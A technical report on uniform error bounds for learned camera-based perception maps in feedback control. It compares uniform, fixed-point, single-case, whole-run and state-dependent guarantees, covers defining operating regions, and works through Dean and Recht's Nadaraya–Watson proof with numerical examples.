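# Uniform error guarantees for learned perception maps and the operating regions in which they hold

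## Learned perception maps and why average accuracy is not enough

A learned perception map is a function, fitted to data, that turns a sensor reading into an estimate of part of a machine's state. It might turn a camera image into a position, or a laser scan into a distance from the kerb. Robots and automated vehicles rely on such maps because nobody can write down a formula that converts a few hundred thousand pixel values into a pair of coordinates. Under a uniform error guarantee, with high probability, the estimate is never wrong by more than a fixed amount while the machine stays inside a stated set of states and conditions, called its operating region. The subject lies between control theory, which studies how to steer a system by measuring and correcting it, and statistics, where researchers have studied since the 1960s how closely a fitted function matches the true one at every point.

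Machine-learning practitioners usually judge a model by its average error on test data. This is reasonable for sorting photographs, because a wrong answer on one photograph doesn't affect the next. But when a vehicle steers by its camera, a wrong estimate leads to a wrong steering command, which changes where the vehicle goes and therefore which image the camera takes next.

### The system and its notation

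Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, model the situation as follows. Time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The state x(k) is a list of numbers that describes the machine at step k, and it changes according to

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k),

where u(k) is the control input, such as thrust or steering. Engineers know the matrices A and B from the physics of the machine. They do not observe the state directly, because the sensor supplies only an observation

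z(k) = g(Cx(k)).

The matrix C picks out the measured part of the state, Cx, which consists of p numbers, and g describes how the surroundings and the camera turn those numbers into an image z. The true perception map h reverses g, so that h(g(y)) = y for every value y of Cx. Both g and h are unknown. A learning algorithm uses images together with position measurements from a simple, noisy sensor to produce an approximation ĥ. The controller treats ĥ(z) as though it were Cx, a practice called certainty equivalence.

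A vehicle drives in a 20 m by 20 m square and finds its position by camera. Its state x has four entries, a position and a velocity along each of the east and north axes. C keeps the two positions, so p = 2. With the origin at the centre, the square is the set of states with ‖Cx‖∞ ≤ r, where r = 10 m and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. Dean and Recht's simulations used images of 300 by 400 pixels in three colours. Each image contains 360,000 numbers, which h reduces to two. This assumes that the camera keeps a fixed orientation. If it turns with the vehicle, the image also depends on the heading, and p rises to 3.

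Feedback means that the input at each step depends on the latest measurement, which depends on earlier inputs. It is used here for stability, which means that disturbances die out and bounded commands keep the state bounded. Without any input, the one-dimensional system x(k+1) = ax(k) shrinks towards 0 if |a| < 1 and grows without limit from any nonzero start if |a| > 1. A controller can stabilize the second case by subtracting a multiple of the measured state. With a = 1.2 and u = −0.7x, the factor multiplying x falls from 1.2 to 0.5, so every deviation halves at each step, provided that the measurement is correct.

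### When an image determines a position

The inverse h exists only if two different positions never give the same image. Dean and Recht assume that h exists and is continuous, which they call reasonable in surroundings with enough distinctive features. A square bordered by varied shopfronts would probably have enough, unlike a hall with a row of identical doors. *Conditional Variational Autoencoders for Probabilistic Pose Regression* (2024) starts from the problem that distinct camera poses give the same observation where structures repeat.

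If the images at positions y and y′ are identical, ĥ returns the same estimate for both. By the triangle inequality, the two errors add up to at least ‖y − y′‖∞, so one of them is at least half that distance. If two indistinguishable doors stand 12 m apart in the example area, no map that works from a single image can have an error bound below 6 m, regardless of how much training data is used.

Different places that look alike also cause errors. *MERLoc* (Baumgartner, Mylonopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how localisation systems that search a database for similar images return "confidently wrong" references in repeated corridors. It reduces this problem by searching only near the previous position estimate. Each estimate then depends on the error in the previous one as well as on the current image, so a bound for a single-image map does not carry over without further argument.

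The model z = g(Cx) also assumes that only the measured part of the state affects the image. Rain, dusk or a newly parked van breaks that assumption, so an operating region has to include environmental conditions as well as a set of positions.

### Mean error and worst-case error

The mean error of ĥ is the average of ‖ĥ(g(Cx)) − Cx‖∞ when x follows some distribution over the region, in practice usually the distribution of the test data. A common variant, the root-mean-square error, squares the errors before averaging and so gives large ones more weight. The worst-case error is the supremum, the least upper limit, of the same quantity over every state with ‖Cx‖∞ ≤ r; mathematicians call it the sup-norm error. A uniform error bound is a number ε that it does not exceed:

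‖ĥ(g(Cx)) − Cx‖∞ ≤ ε for all x with ‖Cx‖∞ ≤ r.

Because ĥ depends on randomly drawn training data, a proof normally establishes this statement with confidence 1−δ, where δ is the probability of drawing a misleading data set.

With a uniform error bound of ε = 0.5 m, both estimated coordinates of the example vehicle are within half a metre of their true values wherever it stands in the square. A mean error of 0.5 m, however, could come from perfect estimates on 95% of the area and errors of 10 m on the rest. By Markov's inequality, a mean error m implies that errors exceed t on at most a fraction m/t of the area, but it doesn't limit how large those errors are or identify where they occur.

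A vehicle localiser can be accurate on most frames and still make large errors on the rest. Quemada-Torres, Jaenal and colleagues (2026), in *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models*, tested a pipeline that retrieves the nine most similar map images and computes the vehicle's pose from them. On 4Seasons, a collection of outdoor driving sequences, its median position error was 14 cm and its 90th percentile 63 cm, but its mean was 1.40 m. The worst tenth of the frames must therefore have errors averaging more than 8 m. The researchers' proposed method, which tracks the position over time, had a slightly worse median of 17 cm but a mean of only 27 cm. They write that in mobile robotics "a low typical error cannot compensate for occasional large failures". In a much smaller area of 14 m², Baumgartner and colleagues found that one learned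 localiser placed 83% of the frames in a static scene within 5 cm and 5° of the truth, but had a root-mean-square error of 27 cm.

Average error is still the most common measure, partly because a test set gives a good estimate of it. The largest error in a test set gives only a lower limit on the worst-case error, because the worst state may lie between the samples. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) add in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* that the bootstrap, a standard resampling technique for judging how reliable an estimate is, typically does not work for a maximum.

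### A fault at a single point

One might still hope that a sufficiently small mean error is good enough for control. Dean and Recht refute this with a one-dimensional example. To put numbers to it, take one coordinate of the area, with r = 10, and let the system be x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k). No real ground vehicle has its position multiply by 1.2 at each step when left alone; the factor keeps the arithmetic short. The controller is

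u(k) = −0.7x̂(k) + 0.5x_ref(k),

where x̂ is the perceived position and x_ref the reference, the position that the vehicle should go to. With correct perception this gives x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.5x_ref(k), so under a constant reference the vehicle closes half of the remaining distance at each step.

Now suppose the perception map is exact except at x = 5 and wherever |x| ≥ 10, and returns 0 at all of those points. The vehicle starts at 0 and receives the references 10, 8, and then 0 at every later step, all inside the region.

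| Step k | Reference | State with the faulty map | Estimate x̂ | Input u | State with correct perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.625 |

At step 1 the vehicle stands at 5 and the map returns 0. The correction of −3.5 that should have held it back is missing, and the vehicle arrives at 10 instead of 6.5. There perception fails for good. The input stays at 0, the state grows by a fifth at every step, and the estimate meanwhile remains a steady 0, which is exactly what a vehicle at rest on its target would produce. From step 2 onwards x(k) = 1.2^(k−2) · 10. (Dean and Recht print the general formula as |a^(k−1)x̄|, with x̄ the faulty point. That would give 6 at step 2, and seems to be a slip; for a controller without memory the recursion gives a^(k−2)r.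 Their conclusion stands.)

Inside the region, the map is wrong at only three points: 5 and the two ends. These points have total length zero, so the mean and root-mean-square errors are both zero under any distribution with a density. The worst-case error is 5 m at the interior point and 10 m at the ends.

Even some definitions of uniform error would not detect the fault. Devroye and Wagner (1980) measure the uniform deviation of a regression estimate by the essential supremum, which ignores sets of probability zero, so the faulty map has zero error on the region by that measure. Devroye (1978), in *The Uniform Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimators*, uses the ordinary supremum and observes that the two agree for continuous functions. A continuous ĥ therefore cannot have a fault at an isolated point. Systems that retrieve a reference image are not continuous in general,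 because the estimate can jump when a different reference becomes the best match.

In practice, no vehicle stands at exactly 5 m, and any disturbance would carry it past the fault in the example, but a wider fault can cause the same failure. If the map returns 0 everywhere between 4.95 and 5.05, the fault covers 0.5% of the interval and contributes 2.5 cm to the mean error, which most developers would be pleased with. With the second reference raised from 8 to 8.2, every start within 10 cm of the origin leads into the faulty band at step 1 and past 10 at step 2. If the vehicle is equally likely to start anywhere within 1 m of the origin, one run in ten ends in a runaway. The controller therefore steers the vehicle into the faulty band twenty times as often as the band's width would suggest. A narrower band reduces the mean error but not the severity of the runaway, so no threshold above zero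 on the mean error is safe for every map. A threshold of zero is not safe either, because the original example has zero mean error and still produces a runaway.

A uniform bound excludes such runs. Let e(k) = x̂(k) − x(k) be the perception error. The system then follows x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.7e(k) + 0.5x_ref(k). If |e(k)| never exceeds ε and the state stays where the bound holds, the state differs from its path under perfect perception by at most 0.7ε(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1.4ε.

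The example depends on |a| > 1 and on perception that fails completely outside the region. With |a| < 1, the vehicle would drift back by itself. Simulations by Dean and Recht suggest that the same mechanism can cause failures in less contrived settings. They trained a perception map for a drone with a downward-facing camera on flights along circles of 35 to 45 m radius, using an estimator that averages the recorded positions of similar training images. The drone successfully followed a near-circular path 38 to 40 m from the centre of those circles. On a flatter ellipse that came within 32 m of the centre, it entered a thinly sampled area, and its errors grew until it left the sampled region and lost stability. It did not recover when perception briefly became accurate again. A simulated car also failed, even though its reference path lay within well-sampled positions, because the training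 data covered too few headings.

### From regression theory to perception-based control

Statisticians have studied this problem as regression, the estimation of a function from noisy samples. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson each proposed estimating the function at a point by a weighted average of the values observed nearby, which is the method behind the drone's perception map. Nadaraya showed that for one-dimensional inputs, under regularity conditions, the largest error over all points tends to zero as data accumulate. Devroye proved a corresponding result for averages over nearest neighbours in any dimension, if the true function is continuous and the inputs come from a compact (closed and bounded) set. He contrasts it with a theorem by Charles Stone, which shows only that the mean error of such estimates tends to zero but needs no smoothness assumption.

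Successive images from a moving vehicle resemble each other, which breaks the usual assumption of independent samples. Hansen (2008), in *Uniform Convergence Rates for Kernel Estimation with Dependent Data*, showed that the Nadaraya–Watson estimate converges uniformly no more slowly for dependent data if the dependence fades quickly enough over time. He also notes that proofs of uniform convergence typically cover only fixed compact sets. The operating region is a similar restriction, but a vehicle can drive out of it.

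In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) studied linear filters that estimate the state from the output of a perception map. They proved that, among the best filters available, a lower mean squared error under the assumed sensor noise always comes with a higher sensitivity to changes in that noise. They illustrated such a change with simulated driving in clear and rainy weather. The result shows that tuning for average accuracy can make estimates worse when conditions change, but it doesn't bound any single error, because its measures of accuracy and sensitivity are both averages.

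In the same year, Dean and colleagues gave what they believed to be the first guarantee of this kind for a vision-based control system. They treated the perception map as a virtual sensor whose error had an explicit limit near the training data, and designed the controller to keep the vehicle there. In a driving simulator, ordinary controllers let the vehicle drift away from the training data until perception failed. One of these was designed for worst-case noise of a fixed size, so it did not account for how the error grows with distance from the data. In 2020, Dean and Recht sampled a whole region densely to obtain an error bound that holds throughout it. They connect their analysis directly to older work in statistics, including work by Hansen and Devroye's 1978 paper *The Uniform Convergence of the Nadaraya-Watson Regression Function Estimate*.

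Current work keeps much the same division of labour. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) separates the physical system, the perception module and the controller. *VISION-SLS* (2026) designs controllers around a perception error bound and checks the bound by counting how many errors fall within it. In one experiment, a constant bound covered 99.8% of the errors along the trajectory. That corresponds to a miss rate α of about 0.002, where α is the share of cases in operation in which the error exceeds the bound. For a camera read ten times a second, this would mean a miss about every 50 seconds on average. Coverage does not measure how large the misses are.

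## How to state the guarantee and its operating region

"The position error is below 0.5 m with 95% probability" can mean at least five different things about the example vehicle, depending on what is random and whether the probability covers one image or many. Let err(x) = ‖ĥ(g(Cx)) − Cx‖∞ be the perception error at state x, and let X be the operating region. The five forms differ mainly in where "for all" appears relative to the probability P.

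| Form | Statement | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | P[err(x) ≤ ε for all x in X] ≥ 1−δ | The training data |
| Fixed-point | For each x in X separately, P[err(x) ≤ ε] ≥ 1−δ | The training data |
| Single-case | P[err(x) ≤ ε] ≥ 1−α for a new random x | The new case, and usually the calibration data |
| Whole-run | P[err(x(k)) ≤ ε for all k = 0, …, K] ≥ 1−α | The start and sensor noise of a new run, and usually the calibration data |
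| State-dependent | As whole-run, with a function ε(x(k)) in place of ε | As whole-run |

### What each form allows a designer to conclude

Dean and Recht's main theorem has the uniform form. The training data are drawn once, before deployment, and δ is the probability that they produce a map whose error exceeds ε somewhere in X. Otherwise, the designer can treat the camera as a sensor with error at most ε for as long as the vehicle stays in X, under any controller and over any number of steps. So δ = 0.05 does not mean that 5% of images give errors above ε. If a thousand vehicles share one map, the bound is true for all of them or for none.

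A fixed-point bound supports conclusions about places chosen in advance, such as a charging dock. For a list of H places, the designer can allot a failure probability of δ/H to each. All H bounds then hold together with confidence 1−δ, because the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities (the union bound).

The miss rate α applies to each new case or run separately. Conformal prediction, which turns errors on held-out calibration data into a bound, normally gives the guarantee for a single case. A designer can use it to predict the average share of misses among many cases drawn from the same distribution. As *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, this average is also taken over the data used to build the bound, but a designer calibrates only once. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier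 Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) therefore uses two separate probabilities. With confidence 1−δ over the calibration data, the miss rate is at most α. (The paper writes β for δ and δ for α.) This requires the bound to cover a larger share of the N calibration cases, namely 1 − α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) instead of about 1 − α. With α = δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000, the share rises from 95% to 97.7%. The square root must be smaller than α, so with these values of α and δ the method needs at least 600 calibration cases.

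A whole-run bound can be used directly in a safety proof. With probability at least 1−α, every error in the run is at most ε, so any argument that assumes this is valid for that run. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) compute every state that the system could reach if errors stayed within such a bound, and prove that a run stays within those states with probability at least 1−α. The calibration runs must come from the deployed controller and have the same distribution of starting states and noise as later runs.

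A state-dependent bound can be small where images are sharp and large where they are poor. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into M parts and allots a miss probability of α/M to each, so the union bound gives α for the whole run. Geng and colleagues allow unequal shares. For a part with share αᵢ, their inequality means that the error stays within the bound whenever the vehicle is in that part, with probability at least 1−αᵢ. A run that never enters the part counts as a success. If only 1% of runs enter it and αᵢ = 0.01, the inequality would hold even if the bound failed on every visit. A designer who needs protection on each visit needs a probability conditional on being in the part. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) provides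 this for predictions of a robot's motion.

### What it costs to confuse them

Suppose training always leaves one 10 cm by 10 cm cell in which the example map is wrong by 5 m, and the cell's location varies randomly with the training data. The square contains 40,000 such cells. For any position chosen in advance, a bound of 0.5 m holds with probability 99.9975%, yet the uniform statement is false for every training set. A vehicle that drives around for long enough will enter the cell. Dean and Recht note that their fixed-point lemma applies directly only to finitely many points. To cover all points, they add a term that bounds how much the effect of measurement noise can change between one of these points and its neighbours.

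A single-case bound with α = 0.05 can hold overall and still fail on every visit to a corner where the vehicle spends 5% of its time. Coverage of 1−α at each position separately would rule this out. However, *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites the classical result that, for continuous inputs such as positions, any method that guarantees such coverage without assumptions about the distribution returns infinitely large prediction sets. The usual compromise is to give guarantees for groups of inputs, such as the parts of a divided square.

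The costliest confusion is probably between a step and a run. Suppose a bound holds with probability 95% at each step, and that steps are independent. Over 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten images a second, it holds throughout with probability

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. On average, five of the steps break it. Errors in successive images are not independent in practice, so the true figure may be quite different. If all the misses fall in the same 5% of runs, the other 95% are free of them. If the misses are spread out, every run may contain some. Coverage of 95% per step is therefore compatible with anything from 0% to 95% for the run.

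The union bound does not require the steps to be independent. If each of 100 steps has a miss rate of 0.0005, the run has a miss rate of at most 0.05, so a 95% guarantee for the run requires a 99.95% guarantee at each step. If the steps are independent, Lee and colleagues' formula gives the permitted miss rate per step as 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K), where α is the permitted miss rate for the run and K is the number of steps. Here that means 99.949% per step, so independence barely loosens the requirement. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which predicts the motion of obstacles around a robot balancing on a ball, states that its conformal guarantee holds only per step, and that a guarantee for the whole horizon would require dividing α by the number of steps, which would enlarge the safety radii.

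The stricter level also requires more data. A useful conformal bound needs at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases, as *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) notes. That is 19 cases for a miss rate of 5% but 1,999 for 0.05%. When each step has its own bound, each case must come from a separate run, so an hour of driving, with 36,000 steps, would need 719,999 runs. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this, because the largest error in each run serves as a single case. Nineteen runs are then enough for a 95% bound, although that bound is the largest error seen in any of them.

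In *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared calibrating an error bound on individual decision windows with calibrating it on whole runs, aiming for 90% coverage in both cases. They used recorded runs of a simulated pusher moving a T-shaped block. The bound applies to forecasts of the block's motion and determines how many of eight planned commands the controller may issue before it looks again. The window-calibrated bound allowed 6.92 commands on average, but 29 of 60 test runs had at least one forecast for an allowed command whose error exceeded the tolerance. Calibrating on whole runs reduced the average to 4.03 commands and the number of runs exceeding the tolerance to 4 of 60. Over 12 random splits of the data, the window-calibrated bound covered every error in only 23.9% of runs, close to the roughly 21% that independence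 between windows would predict for test runs of just under 15 windows each.

Whole-run guarantees have the same limitation on a larger scale. If each one-minute run has a 95% chance of having no misses, an hour of 60 independent runs has a 4.6% chance of having none.

### Why the region has to be bounded

No finite data set can support a uniform error bound for a camera over an unlimited area. Dean and Recht's estimator averages the positions of similar training images, and if there are none, it returns 0, the centre of the square. If the vehicle is 50 m east of the centre and its camera image resembles nothing in the training set, the estimate is wrong by 50 m. The error in such places equals the distance from the centre, so it grows without limit as the vehicle moves farther away.

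A neural network would return a value other than 0, but the data would not be enough to verify it. Two candidate true maps may agree on every training image and differ by 100 m on an image from an unvisited place. ĥ's output for that image must then be wrong by at least 50 m under one of the two maps. Assuming a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs, limits this disagreement, but the limit grows with distance from the data. In the example square, 1,600 samples, one in the centre of each half-metre cell, put every position within 25 cm of a sample in both coordinates. No finite number of samples could do this for the whole plane.

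Stronger assumptions can replace data. If engineers knew that the map was linear, a few samples would determine it everywhere. Waite and colleagues describe the assumptions behind worst-case bounds as "strong and often unrealistic", so they use probabilities over runs instead. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for a learned controller. The quantity it must learn grows with the state, so no constant bounds the error everywhere, and the guarantee holds only in a stated operating region.

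Single-case and whole-run guarantees have the same problem, even though their formulas need not mention a region, because they depend on the distribution of cases instead. Such a guarantee can hold even if errors are arbitrarily large in states that the calibration runs never reached, provided that later runs reach those states as rarely.

### States, conditions and margin

The region should include every quantity that changes the image, such as position and, if the camera turns with the vehicle, heading. Dean and Recht's simulated car failed because its training data, collected on counterclockwise circles, covered too few headings. When the researchers mapped the errors on a grid of 2,500 positions, they set each heading to match counterclockwise driving and called the result a best-case evaluation. It supports a claim about positions paired with those headings, but not about every heading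 at every position. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) makes the general point that a definition needs the relations between parameters as well as their ranges.

The operating region should include speed as well as camera position, because motion during the exposure blurs the image. In a 20-millisecond exposure, a vehicle travels 20 cm at 10 m/s but less than 3 cm at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s.

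The operating region also includes the surroundings. Automotive engineers call the conditions under which a driving system is meant to work its operational design domain. The standard definition quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) includes environment, geography, time of day and road features. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes an industry scheme that groups conditions into scenery, environment (such as weather and lighting) and dynamic objects such as other vehicles. These categories are a useful checklist, but they may be too coarse for a perception map. For example, "daylight" includes times when a low sun shines straight into the lens. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies vision-based aircraft landing, warns that system-level limits do not always match the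 limits in the data that matter to the model.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) treats the environment as a second input to the sensor. In this report's notation, z = g(Cx, w), where w stands for light, weather and scenery, and the operating region becomes a set of pairs (x, w). For a uniform bound, each part of w that may vary adds a coordinate that the training data must cover densely. A whole-run bound doesn't need this coverage if the calibration runs contain the same mix of conditions as later operation, but it then holds only for that mix. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes a similar distinction between inputs within the permitted domain and inputs that follow the distribution considered during learning. For example, if nine in ten calibration runs took place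 in summer, a November run may stay entirely within the permitted ranges, but α no longer applies to a month of such runs.

The claimed region also has to be smaller than the sampled one. Near the edge of the data, a local average has neighbours on one side only, and the vehicle collecting the data does not stop exactly where the operator sends it. Dean and Recht choose target positions from a square of radius √2·r, which has twice the claimed area. For r = 10 m, that radius is 14.14 m, and the extra 4.14 m has to cover both effects. If the vehicle can miss its target by 1 m, the averaging radius, converted from image distance into metres, can be at most 3.14 m. If walls enclose the square of radius 10 m, the vehicle cannot sample beyond them, so the claimed region shrinks to a radius of 7.07 m and half the area.

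Conditions need a margin for similar reasons. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a system that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters over 25 time steps. Where data are sparse or the model performs badly, its developers may make the operating domain narrower than the possible input ranges. The system has to mark its output as invalid outside that domain.

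### A template

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) introduces a tabular format for operating domains because European aviation guidance requires developers to define these domains but does not explain how. A table also works for the error guarantee. The table below covers the example vehicle, using invented numbers. It has separate columns for a uniform guarantee and a whole-run guarantee because their entries differ in almost every row.

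| Field | Uniform guarantee | Whole-run guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Larger of the east and north errors, in metres | The same, at every image of a run |
| Bound | ε = 0.5 m | ε = 0.8 m |
| Probability | 95% that the bound holds throughout X | 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs have no miss |
| What is random | Training data (δ = 0.05) | Calibration data (δ = 0.05); start, conditions and noise of each run (α = 0.05) |
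| Duration | Unlimited while the vehicle stays in X | 60 seconds, 600 images |
| Positions claimed | Within 10 m of the centre on each axis | The same |
| Positions sampled | Targets spread evenly within 14.14 m on each axis | Those visited in the calibration runs |
| Camera and speed | Camera fixed facing north; 0 to 2 m/s | The same, with speeds distributed as in calibration |
| Light and weather | Dry and evenly overcast, treated as constant | Dry daylight, in the same mix as in calibration |
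| Scenery | Unchanged since the survey on 1 March | The same, except for parked cars as found in calibration |
| Controller | Any that keeps the vehicle in X | Only the version used in calibration |
| Data | Number of images required by the proof | 2,000 separate runs, none used for training |
| Main assumptions | A unique image for each position; limits on the Lipschitz constants and on label noise | New runs and calibration runs come from the same distribution |
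| Outside the region | Mark the estimate as invalid | The same |

The row on controllers implies that an engineer who retunes the steering keeps the uniform guarantee as long as the vehicle stays in X, but must collect another 33 hours of runs to renew the whole-run guarantee.

### Faults in published statements

Different papers use the same letter for different risks, so a reader has to check what is random in each case. Dean and Recht use δ for the risk of misleading training data, while Lee and colleagues use it for the miss rate. Peper and colleagues use α for the risk that the model they build from data fails to contain the real system, β for the chance of an unsafe run, and γ for the chance that a new environment no longer fits the model. If a guarantee is stated only with "95% confidence", the reader can't tell which of these risks the other 5% refers to.

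Another fault is fitting a bound that some errors may exceed, then using it in a theorem that requires it to cover every error. Signs of this include a percentile, a coverage rate or a slack variable in the fitting procedure. *VISION-SLS* fits its state-dependent bound with slack variables, which let individual errors exceed the curve for a penalty, but its safety proposition assumes that the bound covers every error. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a valid bound, and that the bound is most reliable near the calibration data. In their simulated car experiment, 12 of 750 runs (1.6%) violated a constraint, and errors above the bound are one possible cause. Even if a bound covered 99.8% of errors, only 82% of 100-step runs would stay within it at every step, assuming the errors are independent.

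A limit on the share of bad steps can also be mistaken for a whole-run guarantee, because both are stated for a new trajectory with high probability, but only the limit on the share has an average over time inside the probability. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for the errors of a learned predictive model. A limit of 5% over 100 steps allows five bad steps in a row, which is half a second of driving with errors of any size. The theorem also adds a correction for short runs, which is 20 percentage points over 100 steps when the target is 5% and the update step is 0.05.

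Some published bounds cover areas without data, so a map of bounds with no gaps is suspect if the underlying data have gaps. Geng and colleagues merge each empty cell of their state space with the neighbouring cell that has the lowest bound. The probability statement still holds, because runs like those in calibration seldom enter the empty cells. But a planner that used the bounds as a map of perception quality would treat an unexplored area as one of the better ones.

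Reusing data is harder to detect. If researchers use the same runs to choose the regions and set the bounds, the bounds will tend to be too small. The paper will then mention only one data set besides the training and test data. In their experiment with a simulated car on a hill, Geng and colleagues avoid reusing data by choosing the regions with 500 runs and setting the bounds with another 1,500.

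The description of data collection shows whether the data came from a controller other than the deployed one, for example when a person drove the vehicle or it followed fixed circles. Waite and colleagues assume that all their runs come from the deployed controller and leave data from other controllers to future work. A uniform bound does not need this assumption, but it does need samples throughout the region, which a few circles do not provide.

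## Proving a uniform bound by sampling the region densely

Dean and Recht prove a uniform bound for a perception map simple enough to analyse by hand. They bound its error at a single image, extend that bound to every image, and then show how to drive the vehicle to collect training images that are dense enough. For the example vehicle, their theorem requires about 1.2 million images and gives an error bound of 0.64 to 0.80 m, depending on the version of the formula. A much cruder argument gives a bound of 0.60 m with about 33,000 images.

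### A weighted average of recorded positions

The map is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. To locate the vehicle from a new image z, it compares z with every training image z_t and averages the recorded positions y_t, giving more weight to more similar images:

ĥ(z) = Σ_t κ(d(z_t, z)/γ) · y_t / s(z), where s(z) = Σ_t κ(d(z_t, z)/γ).

Here d is a distance between images, such as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The kernel κ converts a training image's distance from z, divided by the bandwidth γ, into a weight between 0 and 1. Training images farther than γ from z get weight 0. The triangular kernel is κ(u) = 1 − u for u ≤ 1 and 0 for u > 1, so an image identical to z gets weight 1 and one at distance γ/2 gets weight 1/2.

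Suppose γ = 0.5 and three training images lie at distances 0.1, 0.25 and 0.6 from the new image z. Their weights are 0.8, 0.5 and 0. If the first two have recorded east positions of 3.1 m and 3.4 m, the estimate is (0.8 · 3.1 + 0.5 · 3.4)/1.3 ≈ 3.2 m. The sum of the weights, s(z) = 1.3, is the coverage of the data at z, a count of the nearby training images in which closer ones have more weight.

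The labels are the recorded positions y_t = Cx_t + η_t. The sensor error η_t has mean zero, and each of its coordinates is at most σ_η in absolute value.

### The error at one image

The estimate can be wrong because the similar images come from slightly different places and because their labels are noisy. Dean and Recht bound the error from each source separately.

To bound the error from the difference in place, they assume that h has a Lipschitz constant L_h. Every training image with positive weight lies within γ of z, so the vehicle took it within γL_h of the true position, and an average of such positions is also within γL_h. This bound involves no probability and holds at once for every image with nonzero coverage. It is pessimistic because it allows for the case where all the neighbours lie on the same side at the greatest possible distance. Tosatto, Akrour and Peters (2020) study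 the same term more closely in *An Upper Bound of the Bias of Nadaraya–Watson Kernel Regression*. Rosenblatt's classical 1969 analysis is valid only for an infinitesimal bandwidth, but their bound holds for finite bandwidths and becomes tighter if the user knows a limit on the function's values.

Label errors partly cancel when averaged, so the noise term shrinks as coverage grows. Lemma 1 states that for one fixed image z, with probability at least 1−δ over the training data,

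‖ĥ(z) − h(z)‖∞ ≤ γL_h + (pσ_η/√s(z)) · √ln(p√s(z)/δ).

With p = 2, σ_η = 0.1 m and δ = 0.05, a coverage of 100 gives a noise term of 4.9 cm, and a coverage of 400 gives 2.6 cm. A wider bandwidth lowers the noise term by raising the coverage, but it also raises γL_h, so the developer has to balance the two.

The proof also has to account for feedback. During data collection the vehicle steers by the noisy position sensor, so the place where it takes image t depends on earlier label errors, though not on the error in label t itself. Dean and Recht use a concentration inequality, adapted from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2011), that needs only this weaker kind of independence.

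Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, use a bound with the same two terms to tune a robot arm's controller without collisions. Their bound covers a finite list of controller settings, and they give a separate formula for a coverage of 1 or less. Lemma 1 requires only that s(z) is not zero, but its proof uses s(z) ≥ 1, so the proof does not cover the case where coverage is below 1.

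### From one image to all of them

The bound in Lemma 1 fails for a given image if the label errors near it happen to point the same way. The lemma covers only one fixed image at a time, and the union bound cannot extend it to the infinitely many images in the region.

Lemma 4 therefore applies the union bound only to a finite set of H reference images, with a failure probability of δ/H for each. For any other image z, the proof takes the nearest reference image z_i and limits how much the averaged noise can change between the two. If the kernel has Lipschitz constant L_κ, moving from z_i to z changes each weight by at most L_κ d(z, z_i)/γ before normalisation. Summed over T training images, this changes the averaged noise by at most

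2σ_η T L_κ d(z, z_i) / (γ s(z_i)).

The reference images are used only in the proof, so nobody has to take them. In the worked example below, they come from positions 0.7 micrometres apart, about 8 × 10¹⁴ of them in the square. The formula requires spacing this fine because it treats the weights of all T training images as changing, when only those near z matter. But H enters the bound only through the square root of a logarithm, so an unnecessarily fine spacing loosens the bound only slightly.

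### Driving to random targets

Lemma 4 still depends on the coverage at each reference image. To guarantee that coverage before seeing the data, Dean and Recht prescribe how to collect it. Each of the T training images comes from a separate short run:

1. Reset the vehicle to a random starting state, whose entries are at most σ₀ in size and which the operator need not know.
2. Draw a target position uniformly from the square ‖y‖∞ ≤ r̄.
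3. Compute the inputs that would take the vehicle to the target in n steps, where n is the number of entries in the state.
4. Apply them, together with a feedback controller that uses the noisy position sensor to keep errors from building up.
5. Keep the last image and its label.

The vehicle ends up at the target plus an error from the unknown start and the sensor noise. If a disturbance changes the position k steps later by at most Mλᵏ times its size, with λ < 1, this error is at most M · max(σ₀, σ_η)/(1 − λ). With M = 1, λ = 0.5 and σ₀ = 0.5 m, that is 1 m. Adding a bounded, independent error to a uniform target leaves the density of final positions unchanged except near the edge of the square. The margin around the claimed square must therefore be at least the maximum error plus γ/L_g, the averaging radius in metres.

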